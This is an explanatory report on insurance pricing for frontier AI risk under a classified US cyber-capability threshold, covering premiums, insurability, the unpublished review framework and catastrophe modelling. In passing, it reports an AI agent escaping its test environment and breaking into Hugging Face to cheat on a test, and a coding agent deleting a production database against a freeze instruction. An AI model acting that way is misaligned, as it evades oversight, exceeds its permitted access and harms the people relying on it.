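# Can insurers price frontier AI risk when capability thresholds are not public?

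## What an insurance price contains

Frontier AI insurance covers losses that involve the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its buyers include frontier developers, which train these models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), and deployers, which use them in their own products or operations. Few policies name AI expressly. Most of the exposure comes from silent cover, which is cover under older policies that neither name nor exclude AI losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the silent share of exposure above 90 percent for AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human oversight.

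A frontier developer applies to an insurer for $100 million of liability cover for the coming year, during which it plans to release a new model. An underwriter at the insurer decides whether to offer cover, on what terms and at what price. The US government may already have a finding about the model. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers, but the order makes no provision for insurers. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the administration had still not released its framework in October 2026. So the underwriter has to quote a price without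 knowing whether the model is over the threshold. How much that matters depends on which part of the price this information would change.

### The parts of a premium

The Casualty Actuarial Society (2014), a professional body for actuaries who work on property and liability insurance, gives the usual account of a premium as the sum of losses, the cost of handling claims, underwriting expenses and underwriting profit. It also stresses that ratemaking is prospective, meaning that the insurer sets a price now for claims that come in later. Past claims therefore help only to the extent that the coming year resembles the years that produced them.

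"Losses" in that sum means the expected loss: the average yearly claims cost, which is the chance of a loss times its size. Actual claims vary around the average, and the Casualty Actuarial Society's principles of 1988 call for a "charge for the risk of random variation from the expected costs". This charge is the risk load. It pays for capital, the money an insurer holds beyond its expected claims so that it can still pay in a bad year. Investors who put up that money want a return on it, and a Casualty Actuarial Society (2012) presentation on catastrophe pricing gives the standard formula:

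*risk load = target return × required capital*

The whole price is then:

*premium = expected loss + risk load + expenses and profit*

The risk load in car insurance can be small. If an insurer covers 10,000 drivers who each have a 5 percent chance of one $4,000 accident in the year, its expected loss is $200 a driver, or $2 million in all. The insurer can base its capital on the 1-in-200 loss, a common yardstick among regulators, which yearly claims have a 0.5 percent chance of exceeding. If accidents are independent, a 1-in-200 year has about 557 of them instead of the expected 500, and the extra 57 cost $228,000. If the insurer holds that sum as capital and its investors want a 10 percent return, the risk load is $22,800, or $2.28 a driver. With, say, $60 for expenses and $8 for profit, the premium is about $270, of which less than 1 percent is risk load.

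With only 100 drivers, the expected loss is still $200 each, but a 1-in-200 year now brings 11 accidents instead of the expected 5. Holding capital for the extra six costs $24 per driver, about ten times as much as before. This is why IRMI's *Fair Premiums, Risk Margins, and Solvency Considerations in Commercial Insurance Pricing* says that expected losses "may be a very stable number" for an insurer with thousands of policies.

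A large pool does not, however, protect an insurer that has the accident rate wrong. If the true rate is 10 percent, claims on the 10,000 policies will come to about $4 million, double the estimate, and every policy will be underpriced. Insurers who doubt their probability estimate may therefore add an ambiguity load, an extra charge on top of the risk load. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, expect a similar charge for generative AI and warn that it could price out smaller firms.

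Underwriting means deciding whether to insure an applicant, on what terms and at what price. It also involves choosing how much of the loss to take on. A policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, usually over a year. A deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays first. If the developer's $100 million policy had a $5 million deductible, a $30 million judgment would cost the insurer $25 million, and no judgment would cost it more than $100 million. An exclusion removes a named kind of loss from the policy. Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, to pass on part of the risk they have taken on. According to *Risk Loads for Insurers* (1990), an insurer facing a large risk can decline it, reinsure it or charge a risk load for it, and the risk load is the most desirable option.

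### What makes a risk insurable

Motor accidents are well suited to insurance. There are many similar drivers, and accidents happen often enough for an actuary to measure their frequency. A single loss has a practical size limit. Losses do not usually happen all at once, although a hailstorm over a city can damage many cars together. Most people also still drive carefully after they buy a policy, because they want to avoid a crash even when they are insured.

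A frontier developer does badly on the first of these conditions. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80 percent of deployments of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build. An insurer cannot pool 10,000 frontier developers because there are too few of them. Suppose that the developer in the opening case has a 1 percent chance of a claim that uses up its $100 million limit, and no chance of a smaller one. The expected loss is $1 million. The 1-in-200 loss is the full $100 million, so an insurer with only this policy would need $99 million of capital, and at a 10 percent return the risk load would be $9.9 million. An insurer with a large book of unrelated business would need less capital, since its other policies help to absorb the loss. Even so, the risk load has gone from a negligible part of the price to what may be the largest.

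The frequency of losses is hard to measure because the technology changes so fast. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI agents can finish alone doubles roughly every four months, so a claims record from two years ago reflects a much weaker technology. A policy limit caps the insurer's share of a loss but not the size of the harm. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above it. A fault in a widely used model could also cause losses on many policies at once, which is known as accumulation risk.

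Insurers face two further difficulties because they cannot see everything that affects a policyholder's risk. Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier applicants to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them apart from safer ones. Moral hazard arises when policyholders have less reason to take care because someone else bears the loss. Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people who decide on corporate insurance in six countries, and found that firms which use generative AI heavily, or have already suffered a severe failure, want more cover. They read this as a possible sign of adverse selection. It may be, but heavy users would want more insurance in a healthy market too. Their higher demand is a problem only if the insurer charges them the same rate as everyone else.

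The same study scores generative AI against the nine criteria of Berliner's framework, which insurance economists use to judge whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI scores worst on maximum possible loss, average loss amount and information asymmetry. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that such scoring is subjective, and their scores cover business use of generative AI in general. The developer at the top of the supply chain is harder to insure than the average firm in their survey.

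### Whose loss it is

AI can cause losses under almost any commercial policy. CyberCube, which models catastrophes for cyber insurers, drew up a grid of six families of AI event against eleven types of policy, including cyber, crime, product liability, property and motor. It left every square blank for insurers to fill in from their own policy wordings (Hinton, 2026, *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*). For pricing, a better starting point is who suffers the loss and who has to pay for it, because a secret threshold affects each case differently.

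**A developer's liability to third parties** comes from lawsuits that outsiders bring against the company that made the model. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) gives as examples the $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic reached with authors over its training data and the suit that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, brought against OpenAI. When insurance covers such claims, it does so through technology errors and omissions cover (for faulty technology products and services), media liability, general or product liability (for bodily injury and property damage), or directors and officers cover (for claims that managers misled investors or ran the company badly).

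Here the hidden finding concerns the applicant's own product, and the applicant may know it when the insurer does not. But much of the litigation so far has nothing to do with cyber capability. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that, in a database of AI lawsuits that the research organisation RAND examined, 150 of 249 generative AI cases concerned intellectual property or improper training. The government's test would be of little use to an underwriter pricing those claims. It is far more relevant to events like the one in July 2026 that Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum describe in *AI Catastrophe Risk*. An AI agent in a test of a new OpenAI model found unknown software bugs, escaped its offline test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another company's AI platform, to steal information that would help it cheat on the test.

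**A deployer's own losses and liability.** Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report in which a model had fabricated citations. When a deployer's AI harms customers, the claim may fall under professional liability, general liability, employment practices or directors and officers cover. AI can also damage the deployer itself. Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite an instruction to freeze all changes. Laux and colleagues warn that a company may have no cover when its AI harms only the company itself.

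The deployer may not know either whether its supplier's model has reached the threshold. How the deployer uses the model will often matter more. A covered frontier model that summarises internal memos could well be a smaller risk than an ordinary one with authority to make payments. Insurers also struggle to see how a model is used. Laux and colleagues note that an outside scan can show that a company uses Anthropic's Claude, but cannot easily show what for. A finding that the model has reached the threshold could still hurt the deployer if it led the developer to delay or restrict a model on which the deployer's business depends.

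**Ordinary cyber policyholders under attack.** A hospital or parts supplier that uses no AI can still lose money to a criminal who does. Laux and colleagues expect such losses to generally stay in cyber policies, which pay for data breaches, ransomware and network outages, and in crime policies, which pay for theft and fraud. They also say the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack is falling from months to hours. Victims and insurers may never find out whether a model was used in an attack, which EconoFact raises as a difficulty for attempts to exclude AI losses.

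For this exposure, the government's threshold measures the right kind of ability, but the underwriter has nobody to ask about it. The policyholder did not build or choose the model, so no application form could reveal the answer. A change in what attackers can do would affect the insurer's whole cyber book, whoever its policyholders were. An insurer would care more about how many models have the ability, and how easily criminals can get access to them, than about the status of any one model.

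### Capability is not loss frequency

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a government treats a model as dangerous enough to need extra safeguards or review. It describes what the model can do in a test, much as top speed describes what a car can do. A motor insurer may well want to know a car's top speed, but the price also depends on who drives the car, how far and on what roads.

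Trout and colleagues propose a schematic pricing formula for AI agents. It multiplies severity, probability and exposure (ideally a measure of how much the policyholder uses AI), adjusts the product for the system's design, its sector and accumulation risk, and divides by one minus the profit margin. The formula has no term for capability, which can raise the probability of a loss, its severity, or both, but a capability test result alone does not show by how much.

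There is some evidence that losses can become less frequent relative to use as AI becomes more capable. Trout and colleagues built one index of AI incidents and another of AI use for 2023 to 2025, when models improved greatly. Incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the period. The result held in 44 of the 45 versions they computed by leaving out one or two data sources, but they still call the data too noisy and too short for strong conclusions. The result also gives insurers only limited comfort, because they pay for the total number of incidents, which nearly quadrupled. The index combines press reports, lawsuits and companies' own moderation figures, which may be of little use for estimating the risk of a rare and very large cyberattack. One of its sources is the AI Incident Database, where,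 Hinton reports, RAND found that 599 of 713 generative AI incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes. Meanwhile, the worst single incidents have become more serious, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025.

Cyber capability can also reduce losses, because a model that finds software flaws for an attacker can find them for the software's owner. The executive order relies on this when it provides for "trusted partners" to get early access to covered models, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Whether a new model increases or reduces claims may depend on whether attackers or software owners use it first.

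If the underwriter in the opening case learned that the developer's model had passed a capability threshold, this would mainly change their estimate of how bad a bad year could be, and therefore the risk load. To calculate an expected loss, the underwriter would still have to estimate how many people can access the dangerous capability, how often the developer's safeguards stop them, how well their targets defend themselves, and how much of the damage a court would make the developer pay for.

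## Which AI capability thresholds are public and which are classified

The government's threshold comes from Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to produce the classified test and a voluntary framework for developers who want to submit models. The framework is also unpublished, although the order does not require it to be kept secret. But developers publish their own capability thresholds, and some laws now require them to, so underwriters can read those.

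### What Section 3 provides for

The White House order limits the test to "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would fall below the threshold. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War.

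The order directs officials to share their assessments "as appropriate" but gives no criteria for this, so a developer might learn its model's score, only the verdict, or neither. Strictly read, the order classifies the benchmarking process but does not specify whether the threshold is classified. However, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) and *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) both report that the threshold is classified too.

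A developer that joins the voluntary framework can ask the government whether a model still under development would be covered. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The order also mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models, so some ordinary insurance customers could get early access.

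The 30-day period ends with the release to trusted partners. The order does not limit how long the public must wait after that. It also has no deadline for the government's answer and no appeal procedure. Its closing provisions prevent anyone from relying on the order itself to sue the government.

The last clause of Section 3 rules out any reading that would authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. A voluntary scheme has incomplete coverage. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways gaps could arise: major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

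### The restrictions of June 2026

The government restricted a model before either the test or the framework was due. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Anthropic held back a full public release and, Gizmodo reported, gave a limited group of companies and organisations access so they could look for security flaws. In June it released Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the public version of Claude Mythos 5.

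On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models. The Brennan Center describes the measure as a ban on use by foreigners, but it also affected Americans because Anthropic responded by suspending public access, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). On 26 June the government partly reversed its order. More than 100 companies and institutions would have access to Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The government later lifted the controls on Fable.

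OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the same day, 26 June, but only as a preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements and dates the end of the episode to 8 July, when Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

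These restrictions did not depend on a finished threshold, since the agencies had until 1 August to produce one. One restriction was based on export law and the other on a request. A developer or its customers can therefore lose the use of a model without any formal designation, which is a problem for any insurance policy that ties its cover to a designation.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework had been finished by its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. Officials then presented the final text to a wider group of companies, but did not let them scan or photograph it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting, the companies have since essentially relied on memory.

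Some of the contents leaked in an earlier Axios *Scoop* (2026), which cited people briefed on the White House meetings. They said a covered frontier model is a closed-source model (one whose developer does not release it for download) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. In September one source told Axios the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

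If the leaks are accurate, the framework's definition is broader than the order's in one respect and narrower in another. It covers national security risks, which include more than hacking, so officials might designate a model because of its skill in biology. An insurer could then infer less about cyberattacks from the designation than the order suggests. But the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run, even if they are very good at hacking. A closed model might also not be designated if its developer never submitted it. The lack of a designation is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless.

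During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to the release version. This would help insurers if the results ever became available, because the tested model would be roughly the one customers get.

Several attempts to obtain the framework's text have failed. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation, requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on 10 September that the White House had still not released it. Two weeks after the lawsuit, the government handed over 132 pages, but nearly everything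 of substance was blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In October, two Democratic senators demanded answers about industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

The fullest refusal came on 30 October, when the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld from Protect Democracy all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the office's letter and index. One of the records is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model before release.

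The earliest of those messages is dated 25 June, the day before the limited releases of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. Officials may have been treating models as covered five weeks before the framework was finished. However, the index dates from October, and its wording may be retrospective. Either way, the government has a working list of covered models and partners that outsiders cannot see. The framework was still unpublished in early December 2026.

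### The case for secrecy and the case against

In the October letter, the government argued that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It also relied on a 2015 law that protects shared cybersecurity information and on the confidentiality of presidential communications and legal advice. It defended keeping the partner list secret on commercial grounds, because it had compiled it from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence.

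In August a White House official had given Axios a different explanation, saying that the White House would not necessarily broadcast something just because it was unclassified. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the October letter, in which the government withheld the framework under several exemptions, including the one for classified information. Either the government classified some or all of the text after August, or the official spoke imprecisely.

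Secrecy is easier to justify for the test than for the framework. If the NSA published its benchmark, attackers would learn which techniques it considers most dangerous, and developers could train models to score just below the threshold. Publishing the procedure for requesting a decision, or the rules on who may handle a model during review, would create neither problem. Some of the framework may be sensitive, but it is hard to see why all seven pages would be.

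Critics object mainly to unchecked power. Allen argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without legislation or outside oversight. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the framework also favors large companies, which have seen the rules, over open-source developers, whom the White House largely left out of the preview. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "vibes-based" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS.

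Commentators on both left and right describe the arrangement as licensing in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress bases its argument on events in June, when the government took Anthropic's models off the market and, two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a request to hold back its own. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion on the day GPT-5.6 launched. An analysis in Just Security counters that the administration could not lawfully impose mandatory licensing without a statute, and that the order does not invoke one.

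The order does not legally create a licence, and it contains no penalty for a company that releases a model without review. In practice, a large developer will probably comply with a White House request, since it has seen what export controls did to a competitor. Still, the evidence for a permanent approval system consists largely of two cases in one month, both from before the framework existed. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Whatever the arrangement is called, a model's release date may depend on an approval whose criteria the insurer cannot read.

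### What developers publish

Developers' own thresholds are public. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. In September, Axios reported that a later model, Astra, was the first to reach the company's highest cybersecurity level.

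Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar "critical capability levels", including one for cyberattacks. In the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set formal thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research, but promised only to monitor capabilities in cyber operations. So a developer's published thresholds may not include the capability that the government tests. The companies also define their levels differently and judge their own models, so an underwriter cannot treat "High" at OpenAI as equivalent to a level at Google.

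When developers release a model, they usually publish a report on its test results, often called a system card. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it assesses how much danger a model poses with its safeguards in place. These assessments are more useful for pricing than a capability score.

The federal government used to be more open about AI capabilities than it is now. Gizmodo describes the Commerce Department's testing unit, CAISI, as the main federal tester of AI models and says it shares information about their capabilities with the public. The same article reports that a June White House directive weakened the unit.

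### What the law requires them to publish

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that one incident involving a frontier model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and its results. Developers choose their own thresholds, but they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

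A developer may redact these documents to protect its trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, but the national security exception seems broad enough to let a developer omit a federal designation.

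SB 53 also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but not to the public. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. This may be why, as Axios notes, state laws did not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face.

New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law closely. Under the agreed changes, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and developers must report incidents within 72 hours. The changes also create an office to oversee AI developers within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises the state's insurers.

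**The European Union.** The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories define their own risk tiers for four dangers, including cyberattack, and send a detailed report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. The public gets a summary at most, without commercially sensitive material or details that would weaken the safeguards. The AI Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to regulators, and it set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the rules with fines.

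The numerical limits in these laws are easy to check in principle, but they measure how much computing went into a model, not what the model can do. Developers set the capability thresholds themselves, but an insurer can still use them to guess at some of what the government keeps secret. If OpenAI rates a closed model at the top of its own cybersecurity scale, the NSA has probably reached a similar view. Such guesses are much less reliable for a model near a threshold or from a developer that publishes little.

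### Who can see what

An insurer could also ask the developer whether its model is covered, but it is unknown whether the developer is allowed to answer. The order mentions nondisclosure requirements to protect models that the government has access to, but no leak has revealed whether the framework also stops developers from disclosing the government's findings. In the table, "unknown" marks points that neither the order nor the reporting on the framework settles.

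| | Developer | Government | Deployer | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government's threshold** | Unknown; officials may share it "as appropriate" | Yes, for officials with clearance | No | No |
| **Government's test results** | Unknown; officials may share them "as appropriate" | Yes, for models it has tested | No official access | No official access; unknown whether the developer may pass them on |
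| **Designation of a given model** | Probably, since it can ask for a decision | Yes | Probably, if it is a trusted partner for that model; otherwise no | No official access; unknown whether an applicant may answer |
| **List of trusted partners** | Yes, at least for its own models | Yes | Its own status; unknown whether it sees other names | No |
| **Developer's own thresholds and test results** | Yes | Published version, with fuller reports to some regulators | Published version, with redactions | Published version, plus anything the applicant agrees to show |

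## How catastrophe models price losses that arrive together

An insurer that could fill in every cell of that table would still have to estimate how many of its policies a single AI failure could affect. Property insurers have the same problem with hurricanes, so they use catastrophe models, computer programs that simulate thousands of possible years and calculate what the insurer would pay in each. Insurers often rely on these models when they have too few past claims to set a price, as the President's Working Group on Financial Markets explains in *The Long-Term Availability and Affordability of Insurance for Terrorism Risk* (2014). After 2001, modellers adapted these models to terrorism, where much of the best evidence was classified.

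### From a simulated storm to a premium

A catastrophe model usually has four modules. The hazard module generates events. For hurricanes, it holds a catalogue of simulated storms, each with a path, wind speeds along that path and a yearly probability. The exposure module lists what the insurer covers, including the address, value and construction of each building. The vulnerability module converts the wind speed at an address into damage, usually as a share of the building's value. The financial module applies deductibles, limits and reinsurance to calculate what the insurer pays.

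Suppose a simulated storm brings winds of 120 miles an hour to a house worth $300,000. If the vulnerability module estimates that such winds cause damage equal to 20 percent of the value of that type of house, repairs cost $60,000, and with a $5,000 deductible the insurer pays $55,000. The program repeats this for every other insured building in the storm's path and adds up the payments. Claims from neighbouring houses rise together because each calculation uses the same storm, so nobody has to estimate a correlation between houses.

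To get a price, the modeller might simulate 10,000 versions of the coming year and rank the yearly losses from largest to smallest. The average of all 10,000 is the expected loss. The 50th largest is roughly the 1-in-200 loss, because 50 is 0.5 percent of 10,000. The share of simulated years with losses above a given amount estimates the yearly chance of exceeding it, and plotting that chance for every amount gives an exceedance probability curve. A 1-in-200 loss can come long before 200 years have passed, and the chance of at least one year that bad in a decade is about 5 percent.

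The insurer can now price the whole book. If it holds capital equal to the gap between the 1-in-200 loss and the expected loss, the premium before expenses and profit is:

*premium = expected loss + cost of capital × (1-in-200 loss − expected loss)*

The second term is the risk load, and a shared cause of loss can make it most of the price.

### An invented book of 1,000 policies

If an insurer has 1,000 policies of $10 million each, and every policyholder has a 1 percent yearly chance of a total loss and no chance of a smaller one, the insurer expects 10 claims a year, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than 18 claims is above 0.5 percent and the chance of more than 19 is below it, so the 1-in-200 loss is $190 million. That is $90 million more than the expected loss. At an 8 percent cost of capital, the risk load is 8 percent of that difference, or $7.2 million,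 and the premium for the whole book is about $107 million.

Now suppose that many of these policyholders use the same AI model, and that each year there is a 0.8 percent chance that a failure of the model causes a total loss for 600 of them. This event adds $48 million to the expected loss (0.8 percent of $6 billion). For the expected loss to stay at $100 million, each policyholder's chance of an ordinary loss must fall from 1 percent to about 0.52 percent.

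The expected loss is the same as before, but the annual chance of the shared failure is above 0.5 percent, so the 1-in-200 loss now includes that failure and rises to about $6 billion. The insurer needs about $5.9 billion of capital, which brings the risk load to about $472 million. The premium is about $572 million, and more than 80 percent of it pays for capital.

Claims data would be slow to show the difference. The insurer has a 92 percent chance of going ten years without the shared failure, and in those years claims average only about $52 million. The insurer would conclude from its own records that this book was the safer of the two.

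If the probability of the shared failure halves to 0.4 percent and the ordinary losses stay the same, the expected loss falls to about $76 million. But the failure is now rarer than 1 in 200, so the 1-in-200 loss drops from about $6 billion to about $140 million, and the premium drops to about $81 million. The insurer would hold about $64 million of capital, although the failure would still cost $6 billion.

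If ordinary losses then rise until the average is back at $100 million, the premium is about $106 million, slightly less than the premium for the book with no shared failure.

| Book of 1,000 policies | Expected loss | 1-in-200 loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | $100 million | $190 million | $107 million |
| Shared failure at 0.8 percent | $100 million | about $6 billion | $572 million |
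| Shared failure at 0.4 percent, ordinary losses unchanged | $76 million | $140 million | $81 million |
| Shared failure at 0.4 percent, average restored | $100 million | $170 million | $106 million |

Modellers probably cannot tell a 0.8 percent chance from a 0.4 percent chance for a kind of event that has never happened. Two competent modellers could therefore quote prices for the same book that differ by a factor of seven, and the insurer with the lower estimate would win the business.

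Insurers can base capital on a rarer loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the 1-in-250 loss as another common benchmark, and in this example the 1-in-500 loss would still be about $6 billion. But any single point on the loss curve leaves out slightly rarer events. A better remedy is to base capital on the average loss in the worst 0.5 percent of years, which actuaries call tail value at risk. If the probability of the shared failure is 0.4 percent and ordinary losses are unchanged, that average is about $4.8 billion, which gives a premium of about $460 million. The premium then changes gradually with the estimated probability, although someone still has to supply the estimate.

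### What Hurricane Andrew changed

Before the 1990s, insurers mostly priced hurricane risk by averaging claims from the past few decades. Those decades included few severe storms in Florida, and much of the building along its coast came later. A 1986 industry study examined how insurers would cope with two $7 billion hurricanes. Hurricane Andrew, which hit the area south of Miami in August 1992, cost insurers about $15.5 billion on its own, and eleven of them became insolvent.

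Applied Insurance Research, then a small modelling firm, had estimated within hours of landfall that insured losses could exceed $13 billion. Many underwriters found the number hard to believe. The firm had calculated it from the storm's strength and the value of the property in its path, so it did not need a past loss of that size.

According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, insurers have increasingly used computer models since Hurricane Andrew. A single insurer may have only a handful of large hurricane claims, but the models can also draw on meteorologists' long records of storms and engineers' tests of how roofs fail. A model's catalogue of storms can include ones that have never happened, if their paths and strengths are physically plausible.

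Reinsurers also put up new capital for hurricanes and earthquakes after Hurricane Andrew and the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California, according to *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* by Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a large modelling firm. But insurers do not always want to cover a risk that they can model. Several academics told GAO in 2006 that insurers were leaving Florida because the possible losses were so large, even though hurricanes were far more predictable than terrorism.

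### Terrorism models and classified intelligence

Before September 2001, most US commercial policies covered terrorism at no separate charge. The 1993 World Trade Center bombing had cost insurers $510 million and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing $125 million. Some insurers assumed that an attack would damage only part of a building. The September 11 attacks led to property, life and liability claims all at once. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets put their insured cost at $32.5 billion in *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2006), while GAO had in 2004 cited an estimate of about $40 billion. By February 2002, insurers were withdrawing from terrorism coverage because they believed they could not estimate how often attacks would happen or how much they would cost, as GAO reported in *Terrorism Insurance* (2002).

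RMS released the first commercial model of US terrorism risk that year. Ulrich (2006), a senior vice president of the firm, described the model to Congress in *Terrorism Threats and the Insurance Market*. It estimates how likely each combination of target and weapon is, and how much damage the attack would do. To choose likely targets, RMS used a catalogue of more than 24,000 past events worldwide. About 45 percent of large jihadist attacks had been in a country's economic or political capital, so RMS gave New York and Washington far more weight than their populations alone would justify.

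Unlike hurricanes, terrorists can also respond to defences. RMS used game theory to represent how attackers may switch targets when the government protects one better. For unprecedented attacks, such as nuclear ones, the firm relied on expert judgement and indirect evidence, including a review of material about such weapons on jihadist websites. Some modellers used the Delphi method, which statistically combines several experts' opinions into a probability distribution.

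The estimated frequency of attacks depended on how many attacks terrorists would attempt in a year and what share the security services would stop. Suppose experts expect four attempts a year. If the security services stop 95 percent of them, one attack succeeds every five years on average. If they stop 90 percent, one succeeds every two and a half years. Much of the evidence about that share is secret, because the government does not announce every plot it disrupts.

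GAO found in 2006 that the modelling firms' expert panels worked without access to current classified data. Ulrich told Congress that RMS had not had such access or sought it. He argued that if a model contained classified information, insurers would need employees with security clearance to run it or analyse its output, which would deter many insurers.

Ulrich asked the government to declassify summary figures instead. The most useful would be the number of undisclosed plots over the previous five years, how far each had progressed and how confident the intelligence services were that it was real. Insurers would also benefit from early notice of new kinds of target or weapon. They did not need names, sources or live warnings, since they could not cancel existing policies when they learned of a threat. He also warned that if only the insurer was told of a threat to a building, it could refuse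 cover or raise the price without the owner knowing why.

Classified data might not have helped insurers estimate attack frequency as much as this suggests. GAO pointed out that some federal agencies with access to the data also struggled to judge how likely one kind of attack was relative to another. Still, Ulrich said insurers did not know what they were missing. Summary figures could have reduced insurers' ambiguity load even without changing the estimated frequency.

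### Capping exposure without a probability

Insurers distrusted the frequency estimates, so they concentrated on limiting what one attack could cost them, which they could calculate without knowing its probability. An insurer would draw a circle on a map, then add up the limits of all its property policies inside the circle and what it would owe for employees killed or injured there. If the total exceeded a cap, it sold no more cover in that area.

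Insurers cared more about limiting their exposure to terrorism than about pricing it. Ulrich gave the example of a $500 million cap on exposure within any 400-metre radius. An insurer might add a rule that a two-ton truck bomb anywhere in the country must not cost it more than $100 million. GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2017) reports that other insurers used circles of 250 feet, 500 feet or a quarter of a mile, and that one estimated its losses from attacks at more than 200 landmarks.

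Insurers showed the same preference in a 2004 survey by the rating agency A.M. Best. Of the 155 insurers surveyed, 53 percent estimated losses from specific attack scenarios, while only 19 percent used models that also estimated how likely attacks were, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. As late as September 2013, the insurance broker Aon told the group that terrorism modelling measured how much cover an insurer had at risk in an area, "nothing more, nothing less".

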